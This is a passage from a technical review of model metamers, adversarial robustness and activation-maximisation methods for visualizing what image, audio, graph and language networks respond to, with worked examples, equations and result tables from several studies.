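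The result was similar for two networks that recognise spoken words. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Their recognition dropped steeply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

Changing how a network learns did not always make its metamers easier for people to recognise. Four networks trained without class labels also had late-layer metamers that people could barely recognise. Other researchers had found that image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and that training on artificially stylised images reduces this reliance. Training two networks on such images did not make their metamers any more recognisable.

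People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained visual networks significantly better than those of the standard networks. Training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than photographs. People also chose from a list of only 16 categories, which makes recognition look better than it would be without a list.

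A network that resists adversarial attacks does not necessarily have human-like invariances. Adversarial attacks exploit a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore, whereas an unrecognisable metamer differs from its reference in ways that people notice but the network ignores. A network can have either fault without the other. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation (0.31) between robustness to attacks and how well people recognised the metamers. They also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The version that reduced the distortions caused by shrinking feature maps inside the network had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate layers.

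### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of visual networks and 144 layers of auditory ones, the better other networks recognised a layer's metamers, the better people did. Much of the unwanted invariance is therefore specific to the individual network, and neither the task nor the general design of such networks requires it. Other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that this training removes network-specific invariances.

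People may also have individual invariances, so an image matched to one person's visual system could be unrecognisable to another person. The results would then apply to recognition systems in general rather than show a difference between networks and people. Nobody can test this directly, because making such an image would require more access to the workings of a brain than anyone has. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system can do without most of them. This makes the objection less plausible, though the evidence comes only from networks.

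If people fail to recognise these inputs because of invariances peculiar to one network, an input that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because each network constrains what the others ignore. Fort and colleagues similarly found that averaging several networks shrinks the class region. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested the prediction by adjusting an input to match each network in a set in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. At 80% depth, metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but metamers fitted to four convolutional networks together were recognisable.

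The method did not work for every architecture. Metamers fitted to four vision transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Those fitted to four adversarially trained transformers looked natural but scored low on recognition. This is possibly because transformers share invariances that convolutional networks lack, in which case adding more transformers would not remove those invariances. Lukas and colleagues used other networks instead of people to measure recognition. The correlation found by Feather and colleagues gives some support for this substitution, but it came from metamers of single networks.

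### Graphs and prompts

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect outside images and sound in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, each of which has a list of features and links to other nodes. They kept the links fixed and synthesised new features that reproduced the network's first-layer activations. For one common type of network on the benchmark graph Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of 11% with the originals, yet 96% of the nodes kept their predicted class.

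Xu and colleagues also derive how many directions are free. If a node's input has $d$ features and the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to them has rank $r$, the set of metamers has

$$d - r$$

dimensions near that input. Subtracting the number of logits from the number of pixels is a special case, with one independent constraint per logit. The formula suggests that a wider hidden layer, which can raise $r$, should reduce the invariance. When Xu and colleagues widened the layer from 16 to 32 and then 64 units, similarity of features and agreement of predictions did correspond more closely.

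The study had no human participants and used low cosine similarity as a stand-in for a person's judgement that two inputs are different. Anyone can say whether a photograph still shows a dog, but it's much less clear what a person should recognise in a long list of node features, so it's harder to separate wanted from unwanted invariance. The result also holds only for features. The paper's abstract describes metamers that differ in structure as well, but in the experiment on links, graphs with almost the same structure as the original kept only about 80% of the predicted classes. Xu and colleagues conclude that structural metamers do not exist for the two networks they tested.

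For language models, the corresponding question is whether an unreadable prompt can do the work of a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that it often can. Given a readable prompt $p$, they looked for another string of tokens $q$ after which the model assigns similar probabilities to possible continuations $y$. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

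$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p)}\left[\log P(y \mid p) - \log P(y \mid q)\right]$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, so one can sample continuations of the readable prompt and search for the string that makes them most probable. The strings found this way were often unintelligible to people but led to similar behaviour.

These twins are equivalent in a weaker sense than the metamers of Feather and colleagues. They match only in the model's output, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that two different prompts almost never produce identical internal states. The twins also transferred between models, so an unreadable input need not depend on a quirk of one network. However, language models may share quirks because they learn from similar text.

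### Searching for the most different equivalent image

A metamer is one equivalent input, and it gives no indication of how different an equivalent input can be. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for extreme cases with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. They choose a unit, usually the output unit of a class, and a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$. They then look for images that differ from the reference as much as possible at an earlier layer while changing the unit's activation $a$ as little as possible:

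$$\max_x \|A_\kappa(x) - A_\kappa(x_{\text{ref}})\| \quad \text{and} \quad \min_x |a(x) - a(x_{\text{ref}})|$$

$A_\kappa(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\kappa$, or for the pixels themselves. The two aims conflict, so the method ranks candidates by whether any other candidate is at least as good on both and better on one. A generator trained on natural images turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't use gradients, tries 50 sets of these numbers per round for up to 500 rounds, building each round on the best of the last. Since the method needs only the responses to each picture, neuroscientists could in principle use it on recorded neurons.

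Maximising the difference between the images in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle layer altered texture and colour, and at a late layer it tended to alter the viewpoint or the number of objects. These images are only loosely equivalent. When Tausani and colleagues maximised pixel difference for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the unit's activation fell by 34% on average, although most of the images still activated it more strongly than nearly all photographs did.

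They also made metamers of the same 120 photographs with the procedure of Feather and colleagues, and had twelve other networks sort both sets of images into 12 categories, where guessing gives about 8%. These are the results for a standard ResNet-50:

| Method and layer | Recognised by standard networks | Recognised by robust networks | Distance from photograph at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamer, pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.8 |
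| Metamer, middle layer | 93.9% | 88.3% | 978 |
| Metamer, late layer | 31.0% | 12.1% | 357 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, pixels | 39.7% | 22.4% | 281 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, middle layer | 47.6% | 25.6% | 1,935 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, late layer | 77.9% | 63.6% | 858 |

Metamers from later layers are harder to recognise, while Stretch-and-Squeeze images from later layers are easier. Twenty-five people also classified the Stretch-and-Squeeze images from the late layer best.

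Tausani and colleagues explain the disagreement by distance, saying that metamers stay near the reference while Stretch-and-Squeeze goes to the edge of the equivalent set. The Stretch-and-Squeeze images are farther away at every layer. But at the late layer of this network, the metamers are 357 from their references, almost as far apart as two photographs of the same category, which are 385 apart on average. This also suggests that these metamers matched the layer poorly, since an exact match would have a distance of zero. The explanation fits much better for the adversarially trained network, whose late-layer metamers had a distance of only 8.

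Other differences between the methods explain more of the disagreement. A metamer keeps the late layer's response fixed. Later layers usually retain less of the photograph, so the image has more freedom to become unrecognisable. Stretch-and-Squeeze makes the image differ at the late layer and keeps only one output unit fixed. Maximising the difference in pixels favours extreme brightness and contrast, which can ruin a picture, whereas a large difference at a late layer can come from a new viewpoint. The generator also keeps the search close to natural images, while metamers start from noise without that restriction. High recognition of the late-layer images therefore shows that some inputs that strongly activate a standard network's class unit are recognisable pictures, and that a search can find them if it starts from the right kind of image. It doesn't show that the late layers of standard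 networks have human-like invariances.

The same people also classified class visualizations, which Tausani and colleagues had synthesised to activate a class's output unit as strongly as possible. They recognised the adversarially trained network's images about as well as photographs, and the standard network's images much less well. The generator was the same for both, so the difference came from the networks. This fits the claim that a network's invariances can spoil a class visualization when people do not share them, although adversarial training also changes other things about a network.

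### What an unreadable input says about a network's features

An unreadable metamer doesn't prove that a network fails to use the features people use, because the network and a person may differ only in what they ignore. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the same coarse outline that a person would use, and averages out fine detail. Adding strong, fine-grained noise to an image of a dog leaves the network's activations nearly unchanged but hides the outline from a person, so the resulting metamer is unreadable.

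For example, Feather and colleagues point out that although there is considerable evidence that people use statistics of a sound averaged over time, matching these statistics alone does not produce recognisable speech. These statistics are therefore not enough to explain how people recognise words.

An unfamiliar-looking input can also contain information that is useful to other networks. Xu and colleagues retrained six graph networks on each other's metamers of the PubMed graph and tested them on the original data. The metamers' features had little resemblance to the originals, but the largest drop in accuracy was 4.6 percentage points, from 75.8% to 71.1%, although the paper describes some of the effects as severe.

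Another objection is that gradient descent from white noise may find an unusual part of the layer pre-image. For example, in the three-input classifier from the discussion of pre-images, 91 inputs on the line $(40+t,\ 60-t,\ 30+t)$ share the logits of the reference (40, 60, 30). If gradient descent starts from mid-grey, (127, 127, 127), and matches the logits, it ends at (79, 21, 69), where $t = 39$. It never moves in the line's direction because doing so doesn't change the logits. Starting points in the visual experiments varied around mid-grey with a standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels. With starts like these, about 95% of runs would end on the same 30 or so of the 91 inputs, and almost none would end near the reference.

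In a deep network, the directions that don't affect a layer's output can change during the search. Any component of the image that has no effect throughout the search still keeps its starting value, so starting from noise leaves noise in the metamer. Likewise, the logit-matched images of Jacobsen and colleagues still looked like the photographs they started from. Feather and colleagues chose white noise to avoid biasing the result toward any object, but it still biases the result toward noisy images.

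An unrecognisable metamer refutes the claim that these networks have only human-like invariances, even if it comes from an unusual part of the pre-image, because the claim implies that every metamer is recognisable. The noise at the start of the search doesn't fully explain why metamers are unrecognisable, because adversarially trained networks gave more recognisable ones from the same kind of start. Feather and colleagues also tried other optimisation procedures, and people still recognised the results poorly. But the objection does limit what one can conclude from the share of metamers that people fail to recognise. If that share is 90% in a sample, the share in the whole pre-image may be different. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling could also affect comparisons between networks, if the search finds the peculiar invariances of some networks more easily than those of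 others.

Having readable metamers also does not reliably show that a model's features are human-like. A network layer that copied its input would have perfectly readable metamers, because only the reference input itself would match the reference. Early layers come close to copying their input, so their good results in the recognition test are weak evidence that they work like human vision.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by directly measuring which changes people fail to notice. They took features from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, summarised them with statistics that ignore position, and altered photographs along the main directions of variation in each layer. Eight people saw the original and altered images one after the other, away from the centre of their gaze, and then said which one a third image matched. The researchers made the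 change larger after a mistake and smaller after two correct answers in a row, then fitted a curve to the answers to find the size of change at which a participant was right about 71% of the time.

People needed larger changes to notice a difference along directions from the first layer than along directions from the two later layers. Because the units of change aren't comparable across layers, Kamao and colleagues also compared the images themselves, using contrast and three measures of image similarity, and found the same pattern. They conclude that the first layer is less well aligned with human vision than the later layers, because its features respond to changes that people miss. The experiment covered only three directions per layer in one network, and directions computed from many photographs may suit early vision less well than directions computed for each image. The result still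 contrasts with the recognition test, in which the metamers from early layers were the easiest for people to recognize.

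## What decides which image activation maximisation produces

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is the larger of the two, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. A small network can compute this exactly by adding $x_2$ to the larger of $x_1 - x_2$ and zero. The unit reaches its maximum activation of 1 everywhere on two edges of the unit square, where $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 1$. Gradient ascent from (0.6, 0.5) ends at (1, 0.5), and from (0.6, 0.2) it ends at (1, 0.2). The smaller input keeps its starting value because it has no effect on the activation.

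Now subtract a penalty on large inputs, like the one that Simonyan and colleagues used:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) - 0.25\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

This objective has only two maxima, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a value of 0.75. The penalty has reduced infinitely many answers to two, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent finds. If $x_1$ starts larger, it rises to 1 and $x_2$ falls to 0; if $x_2$ starts larger, the reverse happens. Averaging the two maxima, one of the options Erhan and colleagues suggested for conflicting results, gives (0.5, 0.5), where the activation before the penalty is only 0.5.

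With a different penalty, $0.25\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which penalises a difference between the inputs, the only maximum is (1, 1). The activation is 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1), but someone who saw (1, 0) would probably conclude that the unit responds to one input being on and the other off, while someone who saw (1, 1) would conclude that it responds to both being on.

*Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (Paria, Santara and colleagues, 2016) defines a neuron's visualization as the input or inputs of norm one that give the highest activation, which allows for several solutions. For a first-layer neuron, one solution is the neuron's weights, scaled to norm one. According to the paper, the solution is unique if the neuron's non-linear function is invertible, as tanh is. This is true in the first layer but not in general. For example, if $d = x_1 - x_2$, a second-layer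 neuron that computes $\tanh(d-1) - \tanh(d+1)$ has its highest activation on the unit circle at both (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

### The part of a logit that softmax ignores

Before choosing a prior, a researcher has to choose which score to maximise. Most use the logit of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that a single logit isn't determined by how the network classifies images. Their argument has four steps:

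1. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.
2. That number can be different for every image. One can add any function $g(x)$, provided that every class gets the same one, and the probabilities stay the same on every image. The training loss stays the same too.
3. The gradient of every logit changes from $\nabla s_c(x)$ to $\nabla s_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$.
4. Since $g$ is arbitrary, the gradient of a logit can be almost anything without any change in how the network classifies.

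Adding 5 to the fourth weight of every class in the four-pixel classifier was a special case in which $g$ is linear. A smaller example is a classifier with two inputs and the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The input of length one that maximises the first class's logit is (1, 0). Adding $g = 3x_2$ to both logits changes them to $x_1 + 3x_2$ and $-x_1 + 3x_2$, and moves the maximiser to about (0.32, 0.95). Both versions of the classifier give the first class a probability of 0.88 at (1, 0) and 0.65 at (0.32, 0.95).

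One could even choose $g$ so that all classes have practically the same picture. For any photograph $t$, let $g(x) = -K\|x - t\|^2$. If $K$ is large enough, every logit peaks very close to $t$, so activation maximisation returns practically the same photograph for "goose" and for "ship", while the classifier still labels every image as before.

The argument shows that the probabilities only partly determine the logits, but not which of the possible logits training produces. Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network, and the gradients of ordinary networks often have a visible structure that matches the objects in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask where this structure comes from, if classification doesn't require it.

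Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula splits each logit into two parts:

$$s_c(x) = \log P_c(x) + \log \sum_k \exp(s_k(x))$$

The first part is the log probability of the class, which can't exceed zero. The second is the same for all classes, and $g$ changes only this part. For the logits 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, the second part is 5.24, and the logit 5.1 is the sum of −0.14 and 5.24. When gradient ascent raised the dog logit of the four-pixel classifier from 437.9 to about 694, the probability of "dog" was practically 1 throughout, so the whole increase was in the second part, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

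Srinivas and Fleuret interpret this part as a measure of how probable the image itself is, whatever its class. They define a joint density of images and classes,

$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp(s_c(x))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total of $\exp(s_c(x))$ over all images and classes. Computing the probability of a class given an image from this density gives back the softmax formula, so the definition is consistent with the classifier. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of $\log p(x \mid c)$ is exactly the gradient of the logit, because $Z$ does not depend on the image.

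On this view, activation maximisation searches for a mode, an image at which the class's density is locally highest. Adding suitable random noise to each step would turn the search into Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw examples from a density. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda\|I\|^2$ from the logit multiplies the density by a bell curve centred on the zero image. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that images produced by activation maximisation may be of limited use for understanding how the network tells classes apart, because they come from the implicit density.

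Classification training doesn't directly reward a network for making this density resemble that of real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that some resemblance arises anyway and explains the structure of the gradients. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, by increasing or decreasing the resemblance while training a ResNet-18.

To improve it, they used score matching, which makes the gradient of the model's log density agree with that of the data. Nobody knows the density of the data, but integration by parts turns the objective into

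$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 \log p(x \mid c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \log p(x \mid c)\|^2\right]$$

plus a constant. Minimising it favours small gradients and downward curvature at the training images, so that each one lies near a peak of its class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the curvature cheaply, from the average change in the logit when they added a little random noise to an image. To worsen the density, they trained another network to have upward curvature instead. A fourth network had only a penalty on the size of the gradient.

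They then synthesised images by gradient ascent on the logits and measured how often an independently trained classifier assigned them to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Upward curvature | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network with upward curvature classified photographs more accurately than the score-matched one, but its synthesised images were far harder to recognise. The look of a class visualization is therefore a poor guide to the network's accuracy. The standard network also assigned a higher density to noisy versions of images than to the images themselves. Adding noise can raise the logit, which helps to explain why this network's visualizations are noisy.

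The experiment is weaker evidence for the density explanation itself. The networks differ in accuracy, so training changed their predictions as well as the part of the logits that softmax ignores. The best images came from the penalty on gradient size, which has no term for matching the data's density. Srinivas and Fleuret take this to mean that such networks model the density without being trained to. A simpler possibility is that the penalty makes the logit change more smoothly, so gradient ascent gains less by adding noise.

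### Maximising the probability instead

Maximising the softmax probability removes the ambiguity due to $g$. In the two-input example, the best input of length one is (1, 0) for both versions of the classifier. More generally, if two classifiers assign identical probabilities, the same inputs maximise those probabilities.

Like Simonyan and colleagues, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still prefer logits because a class's probability can rise when other classes' scores fall. Whether this is a problem depends on the question. If the question is what distinguishes a goose from other birds, evidence against the other birds is part of the answer.

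A more practical reason for using logits is that probabilities saturate. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k P_k\,(\nabla s_c - \nabla s_k)$$

If $P_c$ is close to 0, the factor $P_c$ in front makes the gradient tiny, and a search that starts from noise hardly moves. If $P_c$ is close to 1, the probabilities of all other classes are close to 0, so the gradient is tiny again. In the four-pixel image, the dog logit is 377 above the next highest. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and a search that starts from this image returns it unchanged. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor in front, which solves the problem when $P_c$ is close to 0 but not when it is close to 1.

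The choice of score changes the source of the ambiguity but does not remove it. Classifiers that make the same predictions can have different best images if the score is a logit. If the score is a probability, they share the same best images, but a vast number of other images score almost as well. Fort and colleagues found that the region where a network gives a class more than 50% probability is very large. A search that reaches a nearly flat part of this region stops at whatever image it has found.

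Agreement on the probabilities also has to be exact. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change the gradient with respect to each input value by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the gradient by up to 10. Classifiers that are indistinguishable in use could therefore send the search in different directions.

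Results from maximising probabilities are mixed. *Feature Visualization* reports that a numerically easier form of the same objective seemed no better than the raw probabilities, but suggests that probabilities become a principled choice with a strong prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this combination in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Maximising logits gave almost indistinguishable pictures for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". Maximising probabilities gave distinct patterns, but the researchers could not fully interpret them, described the result as preliminary and did not publish the images.

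Another option is to maximise the difference between two logits, $s_c - s_k$. The function $g$ cancels out, and the difference doesn't saturate. The resulting picture shows only what separates class $c$ from class $k$, and in a classifier with 1,000 classes there are 999 such comparisons for each class.

### Penalties and random transformations

Without a prior, gradient ascent usually produces high-frequency noise, meaning strong differences between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to layers that shrink feature maps by skipping or merging positions, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

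A penalty on the norm rules out images with very large pixel values, but it does not specifically rule out noise. Consider two rows of four pixels, 0, 200, 0, 200 and 0, 0, 200, 200. Both have the same norm, although one alternates like noise and the other has a single edge. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, separates them:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

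The penalty is 600 for the alternating row and 200 for the other. The edge still adds to the penalty, so it also discourages the sharp outlines that real objects have. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, reduces this side effect somewhat. The evidence that these penalties help is mostly side-by-side pictures in which the noise is visibly weaker.

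Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the method shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that the search maximises the average score over many versions:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[s_c(\tau(x))\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%, followed by another small shift. This rules out patterns that score highly only when they line up exactly with the network's pixel grid.

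Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured the effect of using random transformations as a prior on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They scored each picture by how far its activations in the network's inner layers were from those of photographs of the class. Random transformations reduced this distance from 736 to 673, making the pictures somewhat more like photographs. They also reduced the logit, which the search was supposed to maximise, by about three quarters, from 12.4 to 3.2.

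### Searching over waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, an amplitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. *Feature Visualization* recommends running gradient ascent on the waves and scaling them so that low frequencies change faster:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The search adjusts $z$, the list of wave coefficients, and $w$ contains a fixed weight for each frequency.

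This parametrisation doesn't rule out any image, because every image is a sum of such waves, but it can still change the result. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2$ up to a ceiling of 1. Starting from (0, 0), gradient ascent increases $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally and reaches the ceiling at (0.5, 0.5). If the search adjusts $u = x_2/2$ instead of $x_2$, then $x_2$ grows four times as fast as $x_1$, and the search stops at (0.2, 0.8). Both points have the maximal score, so running either search for longer doesn't change its result.

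*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier parametrisation only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. The scores kept improving for as long as the researchers ran the search, which suggests that it had not reached a maximum and that speed matters. But when they turned off every other prior, the parametrisation still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

The benefit depends on the weights. Without them, the inverse Fourier transform can't suppress high-frequency artefacts if the search uses plain gradient steps. The transform preserves distances up to a constant factor, so the search follows the same path as it would over pixels, except for the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi write that the unweighted transform inherently suppresses these artefacts, but their algorithm uses plain gradient steps. Their images may still be less noisy because they also apply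 random transformations.

Even with weights, the method has become less effective as networks have grown. Fel and colleagues made ten visualizations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a vision transformer, and found that on average they had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

Their own method, MACO, fixes the amplitudes. It sets the amplitude of each wave to the average over a large set of photographs, $r$, and lets the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

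$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[s_c\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The idea comes from experiments on human vision, in which recognising an object depends more on phase than on amplitude. MACO rules out every image whose balance of coarse and fine detail differs from the average. This excludes almost all photographs, because hardly any have exactly the average amplitudes.

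Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels on three networks, using 500 classes for each. MACO's pictures were the closest to photographs of the class on all three networks. Six other classifiers assigned between 48% and 97% of MACO's pictures to the intended class, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method.

The fixed amplitudes don't account for all of this. MACO also adds noise to the image and scores random crops that cover about a quarter of it on average. When Fel and colleagues tested MACO on FlexiViT without the noise and crops, its distance from photographs was 707, not much better than the 736 of the Fourier method without transformations. Its FID, which compares the distribution of activations over a set of pictures with that of photographs, was slightly worse than the Fourier method's, at 325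 against 313 (lower is better). On this network, the amplitudes helped mainly in combination with the crops and noise.

In a test, 174 people chose which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a class unit more. Those who had first seen MACO's visualizations of the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen visualizations from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations. MACO's visualizations therefore contain some usable information about the network.

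Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that if a network relies on something unnatural, an informative picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images. For example, a classifier might recognise a class by a fine, high-frequency texture, and MACO's fixed amplitudes would limit how strongly that texture can appear.

### Generator networks

Nguyen and colleagues restrict the search much more. They use a generator, as Tausani and colleagues later did, to turn a short list of numbers $y$, called a code, into a realistic image $G(y)$. The search changes the code and leaves the generator and the classifier as they are:

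$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|$$

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of an inner layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The method also limits each number in the code to a range based on the activations that real photographs produce.

This rules out every image that the generator can't draw, including most kinds of noise. The resulting images look far more realistic than those of earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues supported this with examples, and wrote that there was no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is to people. They tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. People's preferences therefore influenced the method's settings, and choosing by activation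 alone would not have led to the same ones.

A realistic picture also makes it harder to tell what the classifier contributed. Nguyen and colleagues argue that seeing grass in an image synthesised for "lawn mower" should make us more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers often stand on grass. If the codes that produce a lawn mower also tend to produce grass, the grass could appear even if it had no effect on the neuron.

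### Matching the activations of photographs

Because of this problem, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids generators. Instead of maximising the score, it looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 photographs of the class.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations from all positions in the synthetic image and compares them with the average of the sorted lists from the 50 photographs. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the averaged list for the photographs is 0, 0, 2 and 6. The sorted synthetic list is 0, 0, 1 and 5, so the mean squared difference is 0.5. The search minimises the sum of these differences, plus small penalties on total variation and the norm.

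This rules out images that repeat a pattern more often than photographs do, because the repetition would produce too many high activations. But sorting the activations discards their positions, so the method does little to directly constrain where things appear. Görgün and colleagues report that it and the other methods they tested have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

The methods were compared on a ResNet-50 by measuring how often the network itself, and a separate model called CLIP, assigned the pictures to the intended class. CLIP matches images with written descriptions. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the class score and also uses statistics of the network's activations.

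| Method | Recognised by the network itself | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% |

The network assigned most of the pictures from MACO and the Fourier method to the wrong class, even though both methods maximise the logit for the intended class, because another class's logit can still be higher. For example, it classified MACO's picture for "Maltese dog" as most likely a "silky terrier".

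MACO did much worse here than in Fel and colleagues' evaluation, where other classifiers recognised at least 82% of its pictures for a ResNet. That evaluation used a different version of ResNet and different settings, and changing even one setting can have a large effect. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, raising the resolution of MACO's pictures from 224 to 1,024 pixels reduced the share that the network recognised from 29.4% to 2.1%.

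People also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. In one study, 58 participants described pictures in their own words, and their descriptions were much closer to the class name for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. The advantage was smaller in a second study, which tested 42 people on a task similar to Fel and colleagues'. For four class units, participants chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. So pictures that are much easier to name may be only slightly better for predicting what the network does, although four units are too few to settle this.

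VITAL's main weakness as an explanation of a class is that its standard objective doesn't contain the class score. It matches layers before the output, and the class enters only through the choice of photographs. If someone exchanged the output weights of "goose" and "terrier", the network would swap its answers, but VITAL's picture for "goose" would stay the same. The picture shows how the network's inner layers represent typical goose photographs, including features the network may not use to recognise a goose.

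Two experiments in the supplement support this reading. When Görgün and colleagues added photographs from other classes to the reference set, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0% with 5 such photographs and to 47.3% with 20. The network still recognised nearly all the pictures. They also tried weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class score. For "agaric", a mushroom, the weighted version showed only the cap and its colour, while the standard version showed more of the mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between how well people understand a picture and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. They object to generators because it's unclear which parts of a picture come from the generator and which from the network, but a similar question arises about VITAL's reference photographs.

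### Keeping the prior and changing the model

The prior has so much influence that it might produce the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by using the same generator on networks that had learned different things.

Some of their visualizations showed atypical views of the object. The picture for "school bus", for example, might show a bus at the edge of the image. They took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), moved all the typical photographs of each into a new class, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The new classes gave typical pictures, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows or a terrier standing on its feet. The classes that had lost their typical photographs still gave atypical pictures, much like the earlier ones. The generator was the same for both, so the difference must have come from the network.

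Another experiment used three networks, each trained on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and randomly rearranged for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The visualizations of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred details respectively, while those of the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so it can't have produced these differences by itself.

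These experiments show that the generator doesn't determine everything, but they don't measure how much each part contributes. Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye. The new classes also contained few different photographs. Only 2% of the school bus images, about 26 of roughly 1,300, were typical, and the researchers made altered copies of them to fill the class. The network may have learned quirks of those few photographs as well as the general appearance of a school bus.

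It's harder to compare architectures this way. The generator gave its best pictures for CaffeNet, whose activations it had learned to turn back into images. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, whose design is even less like CaffeNet's, although both networks classify ImageNet images well. A poor picture for a ResNet class could mean that the generator doesn't suit the network, or that gradients pass less easily through its many layers, even if the network has learned the class well.

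## Repeated runs and sets of images for one class

Two groups that visualize the class "goose" with the same network, score and prior can get different images, because the search also depends on its starting point and on rounding errors. Whether the difference matters depends on what they want to claim. A visualization can be reproducible at four levels.

| Level | What a repetition gives | A claim that needs it |
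|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The same image, pixel by pixel | This code and these settings produced the published picture |
| Content | Different pixels with the same recognisable content | The "goose" unit responds to long necks |
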